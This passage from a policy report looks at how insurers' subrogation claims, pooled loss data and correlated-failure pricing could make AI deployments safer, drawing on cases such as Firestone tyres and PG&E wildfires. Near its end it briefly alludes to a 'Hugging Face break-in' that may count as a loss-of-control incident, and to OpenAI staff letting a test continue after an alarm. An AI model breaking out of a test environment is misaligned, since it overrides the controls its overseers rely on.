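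An insurer also can't sue its own policyholder over a loss that the policy covers, since it would be taking premiums for a risk and then making the policyholder bear the loss. Developers could exploit this rule by requiring each deployer to add them to its policy, as landlords often require of their tenants. Even with separate policies, an insurer that covers both the wholesaler and the developer's liability might win a lawsuit against the developer and then have to pay the award itself. A few developers supply most deployments, so any large insurer that covers one of them will often have this conflict.

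Courts usually won't let the insurer avoid the contract by suing for negligence or under product liability law when the loss is purely financial, or when a product has damaged only itself. State Farm, which had paid for a Ford vehicle that caught fire, sued Ford over an allegedly faulty ignition switch. In 1999 Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that State Farm could not sue in tort because the fire had damaged only the vehicle. If the fire had spread to the owner's garage, State Farm could have sued over the garage.

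Spoiled food is property separate from the AI agent, so the wholesaler's insurer may have a tort claim. A bookkeeping firm whose agent pays the wrong supplier has lost only money, so its insurer will usually have to rely on the contract. Deleted files are harder to classify because courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

### Dryers, cruise-control switches and power lines

Insurers have used subrogation against manufacturers for decades. The record includes cases where the product changed and others where apparently only money changed hands.

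State Farm, Allstate and other insurers sued Electrolux over fires in its clothes dryers. They alleged that lint collected behind the drum, where owners couldn't see it, and that plastic parts helped fires spread. Electrolux responded that it had instructed owners to have the inside of the machine cleaned professionally. No general recall seems to have followed, and it is unclear whether the lawsuits influenced the design of later models.

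Subrogation can lead a manufacturer to make new products safer while leaving dangerous old ones in people's homes. As an invented example, suppose 5 million dryers cause 50 fires a year, and each fire costs the manufacturer $100,000 in claims. Over ten years it would pay $50m in claims, but repairing every dryer at $100 each would cost $500m, so it leaves them alone. Suppose it also sells 500,000 new dryers a year, and each lasts ten years. At the same fire rate, one year's production would eventually cause 50 fires and $5m of claims, so the manufacturer would save money by spending less than $10 per dryer on a design that prevented those fires.

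AI developers may respond better than dryer makers, because they can often fix a model for all their customers at once without visiting them. But some fixes make a model less useful, and the lost sales could then matter more than the cost of the repair.

Between 1999 and 2009, Ford recalled more than 14 million vehicles because a switch that turned off the cruise control when the driver braked could leak brake fluid onto its electrical parts. The switch had power even when the engine was off, so parked vehicles caught fire, and some of the fires spread to the owners' houses. Dealers disconnected the switch or added a fuse. Car and home insurers were among those who sued Ford, but they deserve only some of the credit for the recalls, because the first one came before the wave of lawsuits in the mid-2000s and the federal regulator was also investigating complaints from owners.

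The largest recoveries have come from electricity companies whose power lines started wildfires. In 2019 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), already driven into bankruptcy by its liabilities, agreed to pay $11bn to settle insurers' claims over the Californian fires of 2017 and 2018. Such claims are unusually easy to make in California, because courts there can hold a utility liable for fire damage from its equipment even if the utility took reasonable care.

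PG&E has since started to cut power in dangerous weather and to use settings that shut off a damaged line faster, and in 2021 it announced a plan to bury 10,000 miles of lines. But the state also began to demand more detailed fire-prevention plans, and PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over one fire, so nobody can say how much of this work it would have done without the insurers' claims. Its customers also pay for much of the work through their bills, which weakens the incentive for shareholders.

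Some insurers sold their claims against PG&E to investment funds at a discount before the settlement. PG&E remained under the same pressure, since it had to pay whoever held the claims. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has asked for a law to bar insurers from suing utilities, but lawmakers left it out of their wildfire plan, according to a headline in Claims Journal. Such a law might keep utilities solvent and electricity bills lower but make homeowners' insurance more expensive.

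The homeowners in these cases had lost houses, and no contract limited the utility's liability to a year's electricity bills. Their insurers therefore had large, uncapped claims for property damage. A deployer's insurer often has no large property damage claim, and the deployer's contract with the developer often caps what the insurer can recover.

### Why builders waive subrogation

Construction companies give up these claims by contract. The American Institute of Architects publishes a widely used contract in which the owner and contractor waive their claims against each other, and against subcontractors, for fire and similar damage that property insurance covers. Courts generally enforce the waiver against insurers.

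Suppose ten firms are putting up a $20m building and a welder's spark burns it down. Without a waiver of subrogation, the building's insurer could sue the welder for $20m, and the welder would blame the firm that left sawdust on the floor. Each firm would need up to $20m of liability cover for the same building. With the waiver, one property policy is enough, and the firms can start rebuilding without suing each other.

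A subrogation waiver gives the welder less reason to be careful, but the contractor can require a permit for hot work, post someone with a fire extinguisher and send a careless welder home. The property insurer can insist on these precautions too. Neither a deployer nor its insurer can supervise the training of a model in this way. A waiver therefore removes much more of a developer's incentive to take care than a welder's, though it makes sense on a building site.

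### Two lawsuits over stolen data

Claims over data breaches resemble AI claims more closely, because in both a supplier's software fails and its customers pay for the consequences. Two recent American rulings reached different results.

Blackbaud sells software that charities and schools use to track donors. In 2020 a hacker spent months in its systems, stole data and demanded a ransom. Blackbaud first told customers they did not need to do anything, but later admitted that the hacker might have obtained bank details and social security numbers. Customers paid for their own investigations, legal advice and letters to donors. Travelers and three other insurers, which covered 97 of these customers, sued Blackbaud to recover their claim payments.

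A lower court dismissed the case because the insurers had not set out what happened to each customer. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed in February 2026. In *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc.*, Chief Justice Seitz (2026) pointed out that all the customers had signed identical contracts, in which Blackbaud promised to protect their data and respond properly to a breach. The insurers had named the customers, the broken promises and the similar costs that followed, and Blackbaud could ask for further details before trial.

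The ruling matters because the individual claims were small. Travelers had paid about $1.56m and the others just over $600,000, or about $22,000 per customer. Few insurers would bring a complicated software case over $22,000, but the combined $2.2m is worth a lawsuit. Deployers also often sign identical contracts with a developer, so their insurers could combine claims in the same way when one faulty update harms many of them.

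Subrogation would work less well for harm that differs from person to person. Seitz distinguished the case from New York rulings that stopped hospitals and health insurers from suing tobacco companies over large groups of unidentified patients. Claims that a chatbot damaged its users' mental health would probably be more like the tobacco claims.

The court has decided only that the Blackbaud insurers' contract claim can continue, and Blackbaud can still try to enforce any cap in its contracts. The insurers did not appeal the dismissal of their negligence claim. Even a complete victory might not influence Blackbaud much, because it has already paid $52m to federal regulators and state attorneys general, over 20 times what the insurers paid out.

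In the other case, the medical device company Zoll bought email services from Fusion, which used archiving software from Barracuda. A breach at Barracuda in 2018 exposed data about Zoll's patients, who sued Zoll and received a settlement. Fusion's insurer, Axis, acquired Zoll's and Fusion's claims against Barracuda and lost on both.

In *Axis Insurance Company v. Barracuda Networks, Inc*, Judge Gelpí (2025) explains that under Massachusetts law, Zoll could claim indemnity from Barracuda only if Zoll was legally responsible for Barracuda's wrongdoing, as an employer is for an employee's. Zoll had no such relationship with Barracuda, which the court called "an independent contractor's independent contractor".

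Fusion did have a contract with Barracuda but had broken one of its conditions. Barracuda had let Fusion resell its services only if Fusion's customer contracts limited Barracuda's liability, and its contract with Zoll did not. Axis argued that Barracuda had given up this condition by never using its right to audit Fusion's contracts. The court disagreed because Barracuda was allowed to audit the contracts but not required to.

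Two lawyers who advise insurers compared the rulings for Claims Journal in April 2026 and concluded that an insurer needs a contract between its policyholder and the company it sues. That is sensible advice, but it overstates what the courts decided. Blackbaud never disputed that the insurers could use their customers' contracts, so the Delaware court did not have to decide what would happen without one. Axis lost even though Fusion had a direct contract. In these cases, a direct contract gave the insurer specific promises that the supplier might have broken, but it also bound the insurer to the contract's conditions.

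Many businesses are in Zoll's position with AI. A hospital may buy a scheduling assistant from a small software company that built it on a large developer's model. The hospital has no contract with the developer, so its insurer would first have to pursue the software company, which may have few assets. An insurer that covers the software company should read the company's contracts with both the hospital and the developer before selling the policy, because it will be too late to add a missing clause after a loss.

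### The caps in AI developers' contracts

Anthropic's standard business terms, as of late November 2026, limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The limit applies to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract, so an insurer can't avoid it by choosing a different legal theory. The terms also exclude compensation for indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data. If an arbitrator decided that the wholesaler's spoiled food was an indirect loss, the insurer might not recover even the capped amount.

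OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a similar 12-month cap, but lifts it for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. OpenAI has since replaced that agreement, but ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the same exceptions from the version dated January 2026 in *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026). Its summary, *OpenAI Business Terms*, still describes a cap tied to 12 months.

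Google Cloud also limits its liability for its main services to 12 months' fees, or $5,000 for services it provides free. A ConductAtlas (2026) comparison of its June and September terms lists no change to that limit. Microsoft's standard customer agreement has long had a 12-month limit for subscriptions. These are the terms offered to everyone, and a large customer may have negotiated a higher cap privately.

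Courts don't enforce every liability cap. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe, and the state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. This exception will rarely help an insurer, since most AI failures involve carelessness at worst.

Anthropic's terms would also make it harder for an insurer to follow the Blackbaud insurers' approach. The terms require disputes to go to a single arbitrator, bar class actions, and forbid customers to transfer their rights without Anthropic's consent. The Blackbaud insurers had obtained such transfers from their policyholders. An insurer could argue that subrogation isn't a transfer by the customer, but it might have to argue this in a separate arbitration for each policyholder.

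The contracts can also make the customer cover the developer's losses. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires customers to cover the damages and legal costs that OpenAI owes to third parties in claims related to the customers' applications, and exempts this promise from the liability cap. If someone injured by a customer's app, built on an OpenAI model, sued OpenAI and won $5m, OpenAI could try to recover all of it from the customer, and so from the customer's insurer if the policy covers such promises. If the same person sued the customer instead, the customer could recover at most 12 months' fees from OpenAI, unless it could prove gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Anthropic has a similar clause for claims related to the data that customers supply, except to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach or violation of law.

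A contractual liability cap doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. If an AI system in a factory starts a fire that spreads to the house next door, the homeowner's insurer can sue the developer for the full damage to the house. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive goes further by preventing developers from excluding or limiting their liability to individuals by contract. It also allows an insurer that has paid an injured person to use that person's claim. The directive covers only individuals' losses, so an insurer covering a business has no such right under it.

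### When a lawsuit is worth bringing

The insurer's expected gain from suing is

chance of winning × amount it can recover − cost of suing.

Suppose the wholesaler's insurer has an even chance of proving its case and would spend $0.4m on lawyers and experts. Without a cap, it could recover the developer's $3m share, so its expected gain is 0.5 × $3m − $0.4m, or $1.1m. If the wholesaler pays the developer $0.3m a year and the contract caps liability at that amount, the insurer's expected result is 0.5 × $0.3m − $0.4m, a loss of $0.25m, so it doesn't sue and the developer pays nothing. With these odds and legal costs, the insurer would expect to gain from suing only if the cap were above $0.8m.

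An exception to the cap for gross negligence helps the insurer only a little. Suppose the insurer has a 10% chance of proving gross negligence, which would lift the cap, and a 40% chance of proving only ordinary carelessness. Its expected recovery is $0.3m from the first and $0.12m from the second. The total of $0.42m is only $20,000 more than the lawsuit costs.

The insurer does better if it can combine claims. Suppose it covers 20 wholesalers whose stock is ruined by the same update, and it can recover at most $0.3m from the developer for each. The insurer would spend $0.4m on proving that the update was faulty and $50,000 on proving each wholesaler's losses, or $1.4m in total. With an even chance of recovering $6m, its expected gain is $1.6m. It would sue, but the developer would still expect to pay only $3m for failures that did $100m of damage.

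That may not be enough to change what the developer does. Suppose it could halve such failures, from 20 a year to ten, by spending $10m a year on testing updates. If insurers sued without caps, the developer would expect to pay $1.5m per failure, so the testing would save it $15m a year. With the caps, the testing would save $1.5m a year if claims were combined and nothing if insurers didn't sue. The testing would pay for itself only if the caps exceeded $2m, about seven times each wholesaler's annual fees.

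Capping the developer's liability is reasonable. A developer that earns $0.3m from a customer can't see whether its agent is controlling a cold store or answering emails. The customer can, and is often better placed to limit the damage and buy insurance. Without a cap, the developer would have to charge every customer more to cover the risks taken by the most reckless ones.

Accepting a cap can be sensible for each customer even when it leaves all of them worse off. Suppose the developer has 2,000 customers like the wholesaler, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $5m loss, which produces the 20 failures. With the caps, insurance costs each customer $50,000 a year, ignoring insurers' expenses and profit. If one customer got its cap removed, its insurer could charge $11,000 less, but the developer would expect to pay that insurer $15,000 a year and would raise its price to match. The customer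 would be $4,000 worse off, mainly because of legal fees.

If no contract capped the developer's liability, the developer would pay for the testing and the chance of a loss would fall to 0.5%. Each customer would then pay $19,500 for insurance, plus $7,500 to the developer for its expected liability and $5,000 for the testing. That totals $32,000, a saving of $18,000 a year for each customer. No single customer can get this result, because the developer tests an update for all of them or for none. Insurers could press for higher caps on their customers' behalf, but antitrust law may stop them from doing so together. A legislature could instead make part of the developer's liability impossible to waive.

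### Paying the victim first

Britain chose a different arrangement for self-driving cars in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while legally driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victims, whether or not anyone was careless. Victims must show that the car caused the accident, but they don't have to find the fault in its software. The insurance also covers the person in the driving seat, unless that person carelessly switched the system on when the car shouldn't have been driving itself.

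The insurer can then recover from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. It uses the victim's rights rather than the car owner's. A pedestrian hasn't signed a contract with the manufacturer, so a liability cap in the owner's purchase agreement can't reduce what the insurer recovers for the pedestrian's injuries. The insurer normally has two years to sue after the victim's compensation is settled.

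The act also lets a policy exclude the owner's own injuries if the owner made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update that he knew, or should have known, was critical for safety. The insurer still has to pay an injured pedestrian, but it may be able to recover the money from the owner.

The insurer takes over the hardest part of the victim's case, which is proving that the manufacturer was negligent or sold a defective product. British product liability law wasn't written with software in mind. If the insurer can't prove its case, it bears the loss and premiums rise for car owners, while the manufacturer pays nothing. There is no record of recoveries to show how often this will happen, because by 2025 the government had not listed any vehicle as self-driving under the act. Parliament passed another act in 2024 that provides for a new approval system, access to vehicle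 data and official investigations of accidents.

### A version for AI agents

A similar law could require a deployer's insurer to compensate people whom an AI agent harms, then let the insurer seek repayment from the developer. Legislators would first have to define when an agent is acting on its own. This is harder than for a car, whose computer can record whether it was driving itself, because a person may approve some of an agent's actions and only glance at others. The law could cover any action that no person specifically approved, and the agent's log would normally show which actions these were. Deployers might respond by having employees approve every action without reviewing it, so a court would need to be able to disregard an approval given in, for example, two seconds.

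They would also have to choose which losses to include. The British act covers death, injury and damage to property, but excludes damage to the car itself. AI agents mostly cause financial losses, which can spread from one business to the next without an obvious limit. A first version could cover physical harm and money that an agent sends to the wrong person, because both have an identifiable victim and a measurable cost. It could apply only to listed tasks, such as dispensing medicine, making payments or controlling equipment in buildings.

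Giving the insurer the victim's rights would solve much of the problem with contract caps, but only for harm to outsiders. When the wholesaler's own food spoils, the wholesaler is the victim, and it has agreed to the cap. Subrogation will do little in such cases unless the law overrides the caps. The law would also have to stop developers from using indemnity clauses to get the money back from the deployer.

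The insurer would need evidence that only the developer has. If developers had to keep each model version for a few years and let an independent tester rerun the failure on it, insurers would be more likely to win justified claims. If better evidence raised the insurer's chance of winning the cold-store case from 50% to 70%, its expected gain without a cap would rise from $1.1m to $1.7m. The developer could use the same tests to defeat a claim when the deployer was at fault.

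Finally, suing has to cost less. If a lawsuit costs $0.4m and gives an insurer an even chance of recovering 60% of what it paid, only claims above about $1.33m are worth pursuing. American car insurers already settle many disputes with each other through a not-for-profit arbitration company instead of the courts. If a similar process cost $50,000, claims above about $167,000 would be worth pursuing. The law could cut costs further by fixing each side's share in advance, for example by charging the developer half of every loss. But the developer would then also pay for deployers' carelessness, and before setting a premium, its insurer would want to know which deployers had been careless. A better rule might start from equal shares and let either side use the logs and reruns to show that the other was mostly to blame.

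## Collecting loss data and using it to find hazards

An insurer that sues over goods spoiled in one cold store learns why that store failed, but somebody has to compare claims to find out whether other stores are failing for the same reason.

To learn about safety from claims, someone first has to read the files and record the cause of each loss using the same categories. Insurers then combine their records, and analysts divide the number of losses by the amount of use, so that a product doesn't look dangerous just because it is popular. Finally, someone has to change the product or the way people use it.

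Combining records matters because each insurer sees few claims. Suppose a faulty update doubles the number of wrong payments by an AI agent, and five insurers each get four claims in a year instead of the expected two. Chance alone would give an insurer four or more claims about one year in seven, so none would take much notice. Together they have 20 claims instead of the expected ten, and chance alone would produce at least 20 only about once in 300 years.

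### Anaesthesia claims

In the early 1980s, anaesthetists were only 3% of the American doctors with malpractice insurance, but their patients received 11% of the money that insurers paid for injuries, and their premiums soared. In 1984 their professional body, the American Society of Anesthesiologists, started the Closed Claims Project to find out what was injuring patients. Cheney (1999), the project's director, explains in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* that severe injuries were too rare to study well from hospital records, even when records from several hospitals were combined. But insurers had already gathered cases from across the country. The file on a closed claim, one that the insurer has finished with, typically contained the medical records, statements from staff, experts' opinions and the cost of the settlement.

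Volunteer anaesthetists went to the insurers' offices, read the files and filled in a standard form. A project specialist then checked each judgment about the cause, and three specialists discussed any case on which reviewers still disagreed. The database left out the names of patients, doctors, hospitals and insurers. Doctors owned most of the insurers that opened their files at the start, according to APSF's *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (1986), so the owners had a professional interest in the findings. By 1999 the project had more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers.

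The first 900 claims included 14 cases in which a healthy patient's heart suddenly stopped during spinal anaesthesia. Staff had responded properly by the standards of the time, yet six patients died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage. Few anaesthetists would ever see even one such case. The researchers advised giving adrenaline early when a patient's pulse and blood pressure drop sharply.

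Breathing problems caused many more of the deaths and brain injuries. Some patients got too little air, and others had the breathing tube placed in the gullet instead of the windpipe. A pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and a carbon dioxide monitor can reveal these problems in time. The society added both monitors to its standards. The claims data were the only substantial national evidence supporting the change, though Cheney doesn't say they caused it.

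The project also found 72 claims involving the equipment that delivers gas to patients, often because a tube had come loose or someone had connected it wrongly. Reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented 78% of these injuries, according to *Patient Injuries from Anesthesia Gas Delivery Equipment*. Manufacturers improved their designs, and by the 2000s this equipment accounted for 1% of claims.

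Anaesthesia became much safer, but it is unclear how much the project contributed. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the recommended practices. Some of the fall in deaths may have come before 1984. Deaths and brain damage made up 56% of claims in the 1970s and 31% in the early 1990s, but the project's own researchers concluded in 2006 that this decline seemed unrelated to the spread of monitors. A trial could hardly settle the matter, because even 20,000 patients would have had only about two deaths at the 1970s rate.

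The project also couldn't calculate how risky anaesthesia was, because nobody had counted the operations that went well. A registry of cardiac arrests in children, set up in 1994, made that calculation possible for one type of accident. Its 63 hospitals reported nearly 300 cases among more than a million anaesthetics, and the researchers put the rate at 2.7 per 10,000. A hospital could compare its own rate with that figure.

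### Claims by car model

Car insurers solved the counting problem by pooling their policy records as well as their claims. They fund the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, which examined Waymo's crashes. IIHS's *Auto insurance* explains that, for each car model, HLDI multiplies the number of claims per insured car per year by the average payment per claim.

The cost of insuring a car depends on both how often claims occur and how much each one costs. HLDI's *Collision summary 2025* (2025) reports that the smallest four-door cars had 49% more collision claims than the average vehicle, but each claim cost 22% less, so insuring them against collisions cost only 16% more than average. IIHS's *Insurance losses by make and model* gives such results for hundreds of models. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, republishes the collision figures and notes that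 many insurers use them to adjust their prices. A bad record therefore makes a manufacturer's cars more expensive to own.

HLDI can also measure whether a software update works. According to HLDI (2024), only 26% of 2015 Hyundai and Kia models had an electronic immobiliser as standard, compared with 96% of other manufacturers' models. Thieves used social media to spread instructions for stealing the cars, and the companies responded with an anti-theft software upgrade. HLDI knew which cars had the upgrade. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* reports that theft claims were 53% less frequent for those cars, and thefts of the whole car 64% less frequent. A year later, HLDI (2025) put the reduction in theft claims at 46%. Vandalism claims rose, possibly because thieves broke in before discovering that they couldn't start the car. Owners who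 got the upgrade may also have parked more carefully, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large reduction. AI insurers could judge model updates in the same way if they recorded which model version was involved in each claim.

IIHS also crashes new cars into barriers and publishes ratings. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of death or serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and they credit the ratings for much of the reduction. Newer cars also had more airbags, so I put more weight on a narrower result.

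The institute's researchers found in 2011 that drivers of cars with the best side-impact rating were about 70% less likely to die in a driver's-side crash than drivers of cars with the worst rating.

### State Farm's email about Firestone tyres

In 1998 State Farm insured one in five American cars. Samuel Boyden, a researcher there, collected reports from its local claims offices, partly to help colleagues recover money from manufacturers. He noticed that the tread was peeling off certain Firestone tyres, mostly on Ford Explorers, which could then roll over. The hearing record of the House Committee on Commerce (2001) shows how long it took for anyone to act:

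- On 22 July 1998, Boyden emailed the regulator about 21 failures, 14 of them on Explorers. He got no particular response.
- In the summer and December of 1999, he raised the problem again by phone.
- In February 2000, a Houston television station broadcast an investigation, and viewers began complaining to the regulator.
- In April 2000, the regulator asked Boyden for more information, and he sent details of 70 reports.
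- In May 2000, the regulator opened an investigation.
- On 9 August 2000, Firestone announced a recall. About 6.5 million of the tyres were still on the road.

The recall came just over two years after the first email. The regulator eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths, though nobody can say how many a faster response would have prevented. According to Insurance Journal (2000), State Farm had been asking Firestone to reimburse it for accidents the tyres caused. Subrogation therefore helped reveal the hazard but did not get the tyres off the road.

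Twenty-one failures among millions of tyres are weak evidence without a rate to compare them with. Firestone had far better evidence in about 1,800 claims since 1992, but the regulator had not asked for them and Firestone had not shared them. When Ford obtained the claims in the summer of 2000, it sorted them by factory, date and type of tyre. Firestone's factory in Decatur, Illinois, made about 17.5% of the tyres in question but accounted for 57% of the tread separations in 1999, so a Decatur tyre was about six times as likely to lose its tread as one made elsewhere. The recall followed within about two months.

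Congress responded that autumn with a law that makes car and tyre manufacturers send the regulator their claims data and tell it about recalls abroad. Ford had replaced tyres in Saudi Arabia in 1999 without telling the regulator.

### Why companies keep loss data to themselves

An insurer that knows which AI systems fail can undercut its rivals on the safe ones and leave them the rest. Trout and colleagues say this rivalry is the main reason American insurers don't pool claims data, since antitrust law allows it. Major cyber insurers did not set up a joint data company, CyberAcuView, until 2021. Trout and colleagues argue that AI insurers have less to lose by sharing, since their data will be out of date within months. But that also means shared data would be useful for less time. The anaesthetists' society got around the rivalry between insurers by paying for the research itself, so the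 insurers only had to give access to their files.

Confidential settlements hide losses from everyone except the parties and their insurers. Ford gave the committee a list of 21 settlements over tread separation, dating back to 1996, in which Firestone had paid at least $12.5m. Other drivers might have changed their tyres if they had known about these settlements. An insurer can add a settled claim to a database without naming anyone, as long as the settlement agreement allows it.

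Legal privilege is harder to get around. If American lawyers commission an investigator's report to prepare for a lawsuit, they can often withhold it from the people suing their client. The claimants can still demand the logs and question the staff, but they have to repeat the analysis. But in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on a huge data breach, partly because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit.

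Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to cyberattacks. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, and sometimes not to write a report at all. Many lawyers also refused to give insurers written findings. A company that never receives recommendations will find it harder to fix its weaknesses, though interviews can't show how many later attacks a franker report would have prevented.

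A legislature could protect the analysis that a company sends to a shared database while leaving the logs and witnesses available to claimants. Aviation has a similar arrangement. Pilots report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly.

### What exists for AI in 2026

The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database, which relies on news stories and volunteers. Researchers at MIT classify its entries, and George Washington University keeps a separate database of AI lawsuits. These databases are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they rarely show what an incident cost, and they don't record how much people used the system, so an insurer can't calculate a rate or a premium from them. They also miss most failures inside companies, which have little reason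 to publicise them.

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared database that combines public reports with their own claims. Each entry would describe the system, the underlying model and version, the type of harm, the estimated loss and the cause, with logs where available. Language models could do much of the work of turning claim files into standard entries, though someone would have to check their judgments about causes, as the anaesthetists did. Some large brokers have started collecting such data, but each collection covers only part of the market.

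Governments have begun to require reports of the worst incidents. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to its emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers, for example, an injury caused by a loss of control over a model. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it would have depended on less clear parts of the definition. The office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

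New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Because the department regulates insurers, it might see the value of the reports for underwriting. The EU's AI Act provides for reports from companies that supply high-risk systems or the most capable general-purpose models, but Trout and colleagues expect much of this information to stay with the authorities.

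None of these laws would apply to the bookkeeping firm's $40,000 payment to a fraudster. Insurers will see far more losses of that size than catastrophes, and they can learn about the smaller losses only from their own claims.

### Comparing incidents with usage

Trout and colleagues tried to work out whether AI is getting safer per unit of use, much as road-safety researchers count deaths per mile. They built an index of incidents from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on misuse. Their usage index combines the numbers of users and messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending. Both indexes are set to 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

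A drop in reporting alone could produce that result. If the true rate of incidents stayed the same, but the share that reached the public fell from 50% to 10% as journalists lost interest in ordinary chatbot mistakes, the index would show the same 80% fall. According to the report, growing underreporting is probably a serious problem.

The index also combines different kinds of events, such as lawsuits, which allege harm, and banned accounts, which may mean that the company prevented it. A company that hires more moderators will find more misuse even if its users behave no worse. Newer models also process far more text to answer the same question, which makes usage appear to grow faster than it did.

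The size of the fall depends heavily on which figures one compares. Public incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91% over two years. OpenAI's moderation figures fell by only 12.5% relative to ChatGPT messages over one year, and this is the only comparison within one company. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions the researchers tested, but most of those 44 share the same flaws. In the remaining version, which left out both lawsuits and the AI Incident Database, the ratio rose more than sevenfold. The researchers attribute that rise partly to missing data for 2023.

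Even a real fall in the incident rate might not make insurance cheaper. If incidents per use fell by 80% while the average cost of an incident rose sixfold, expected losses per use would rise by 20%.

### Lessons that outlast a model

An anaesthesia claim typically took about five years to close. If AI claims took as long, those closing in December 2026 would be about systems from before ChatGPT. This delay is the strongest reason to doubt that claims can make AI safer, and it rules out simply copying the Closed Claims Project.

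However, insurers don't have to wait for a claim to close. Boyden spotted the tyre problem from reports by local offices, and HLDI measured the effect of the anti-theft upgrade while cars without it were still on the road. An AI insurer could record the suspected cause and the model version when a policyholder first reports a loss, then add the final cost later. Some early guesses would be wrong, but a cluster of similar reports after an update would be enough reason to investigate.

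Some of what insurers learn will still go out of date quickly. A model's failure rate is a poor guide to its successor's, and a developer may block a particular trick within days. But a payment to the wrong supplier costs about as much whichever model makes it. Claims can also reveal weaknesses in how companies work, such as giving an agent access it doesn't need, keeping no logs or, as OpenAI's staff did in June, letting a test continue after an alarm.

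Insurers can check whether a precaution keeps working by comparing its effect across models. Suppose agents that make payments without human approval cause 40, 20 and 10 losses per million payments with three successive models, and agents that need approval cause 10, 5 and 2.5. Approval has prevented 75% of the losses with every model, so an insurer can reasonably offer a discount for it with the fourth model. If approval had instead prevented 75%, then 50%, then 20%, the reviewers would probably be missing the kinds of mistakes that newer models make, and the insurer should look for a better precaution.

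## Limiting losses that strike many policyholders at once

Pooled claims can reveal a faulty update within weeks, but by then everyone who installed it may have a claim. An insurer can price each policy correctly and still go bankrupt if too many policyholders suffer losses from the same cause in the same year.

### What correlation adds to the premium

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1m loss in a year, so it expects to pay $10m a year. If the losses are independent, meaning that one policyholder's loss doesn't make another's more likely, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Claims would then exceed about $19m in only one year in 200.

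Now suppose 800 of the policyholders use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance of failing for all of them at once. The insurer would still pay an average of $10m a year, but one year in 100 it would owe about $800m. Its loss in a one-in-200 year therefore rises from $19m to about $800m.

An insurer has to hold enough capital to survive a very bad year, which European rules set at the one-in-200 level. The investors who provide the capital want a return, say 8% a year. Premiums already cover the expected $10m of losses, so if losses are independent the insurer needs $9m of capital, and the return on it adds about $700 to each premium. With the shared model, the insurer needs about $790m, which adds about $63,000. Before expenses, the premium rises from $10,700 to about $73,000, although the average payout is the same. Few deployers would pay $73,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance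 of losing $1m.

The one-in-200 standard doesn't require insurers to hold capital for rarer losses. If the shared model had a 0.4% chance of failing each year instead of 1%, the insurer could meet the standard with a few million dollars of capital, but it would still owe $800m one year in 250.

### How many companies depend on the same models

Nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents rely on each developer, according to Trout and colleagues, so insurers must rely on market surveys. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those shares may be out of date, since Menlo Ventures (2026) puts total company spending on AI in 2026 at $177bn, more than four times the 2025 figure. Two companies have 70% of the $34bn market for AI coding tools (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending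 reached $34 billion this year*).

A survey of agent platforms found a less lopsided market. Of the 162 companies that named a main platform, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Spending figures give more weight to heavy users, whereas an insurer's loss depends on how many policyholders a failure hits and how much cover each has. Even if only a third of the 1,000 policyholders in the example shared a model, its failure would cost about $333m.

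Market shares can overstate the danger, because each developer sells several models and they may have different faults. Trout and colleagues add that most companies that build AI applications keep a backup model from another developer ready. A backup works well when a model goes offline, but it helps much less when the model keeps running and gives wrong answers, because the deployer may not realise that it should switch. Market shares can also understate the danger. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on, so customers of different developers may lose service at the same time.

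If the 800 policyholders were divided evenly among three unrelated models, the one-in-200 year would cost about $270m and the extra charge would fall from $63,000 to about $21,000 per policy. An insurer could therefore charge much less by spreading its policies across developers, provided the developers' models don't fail together.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

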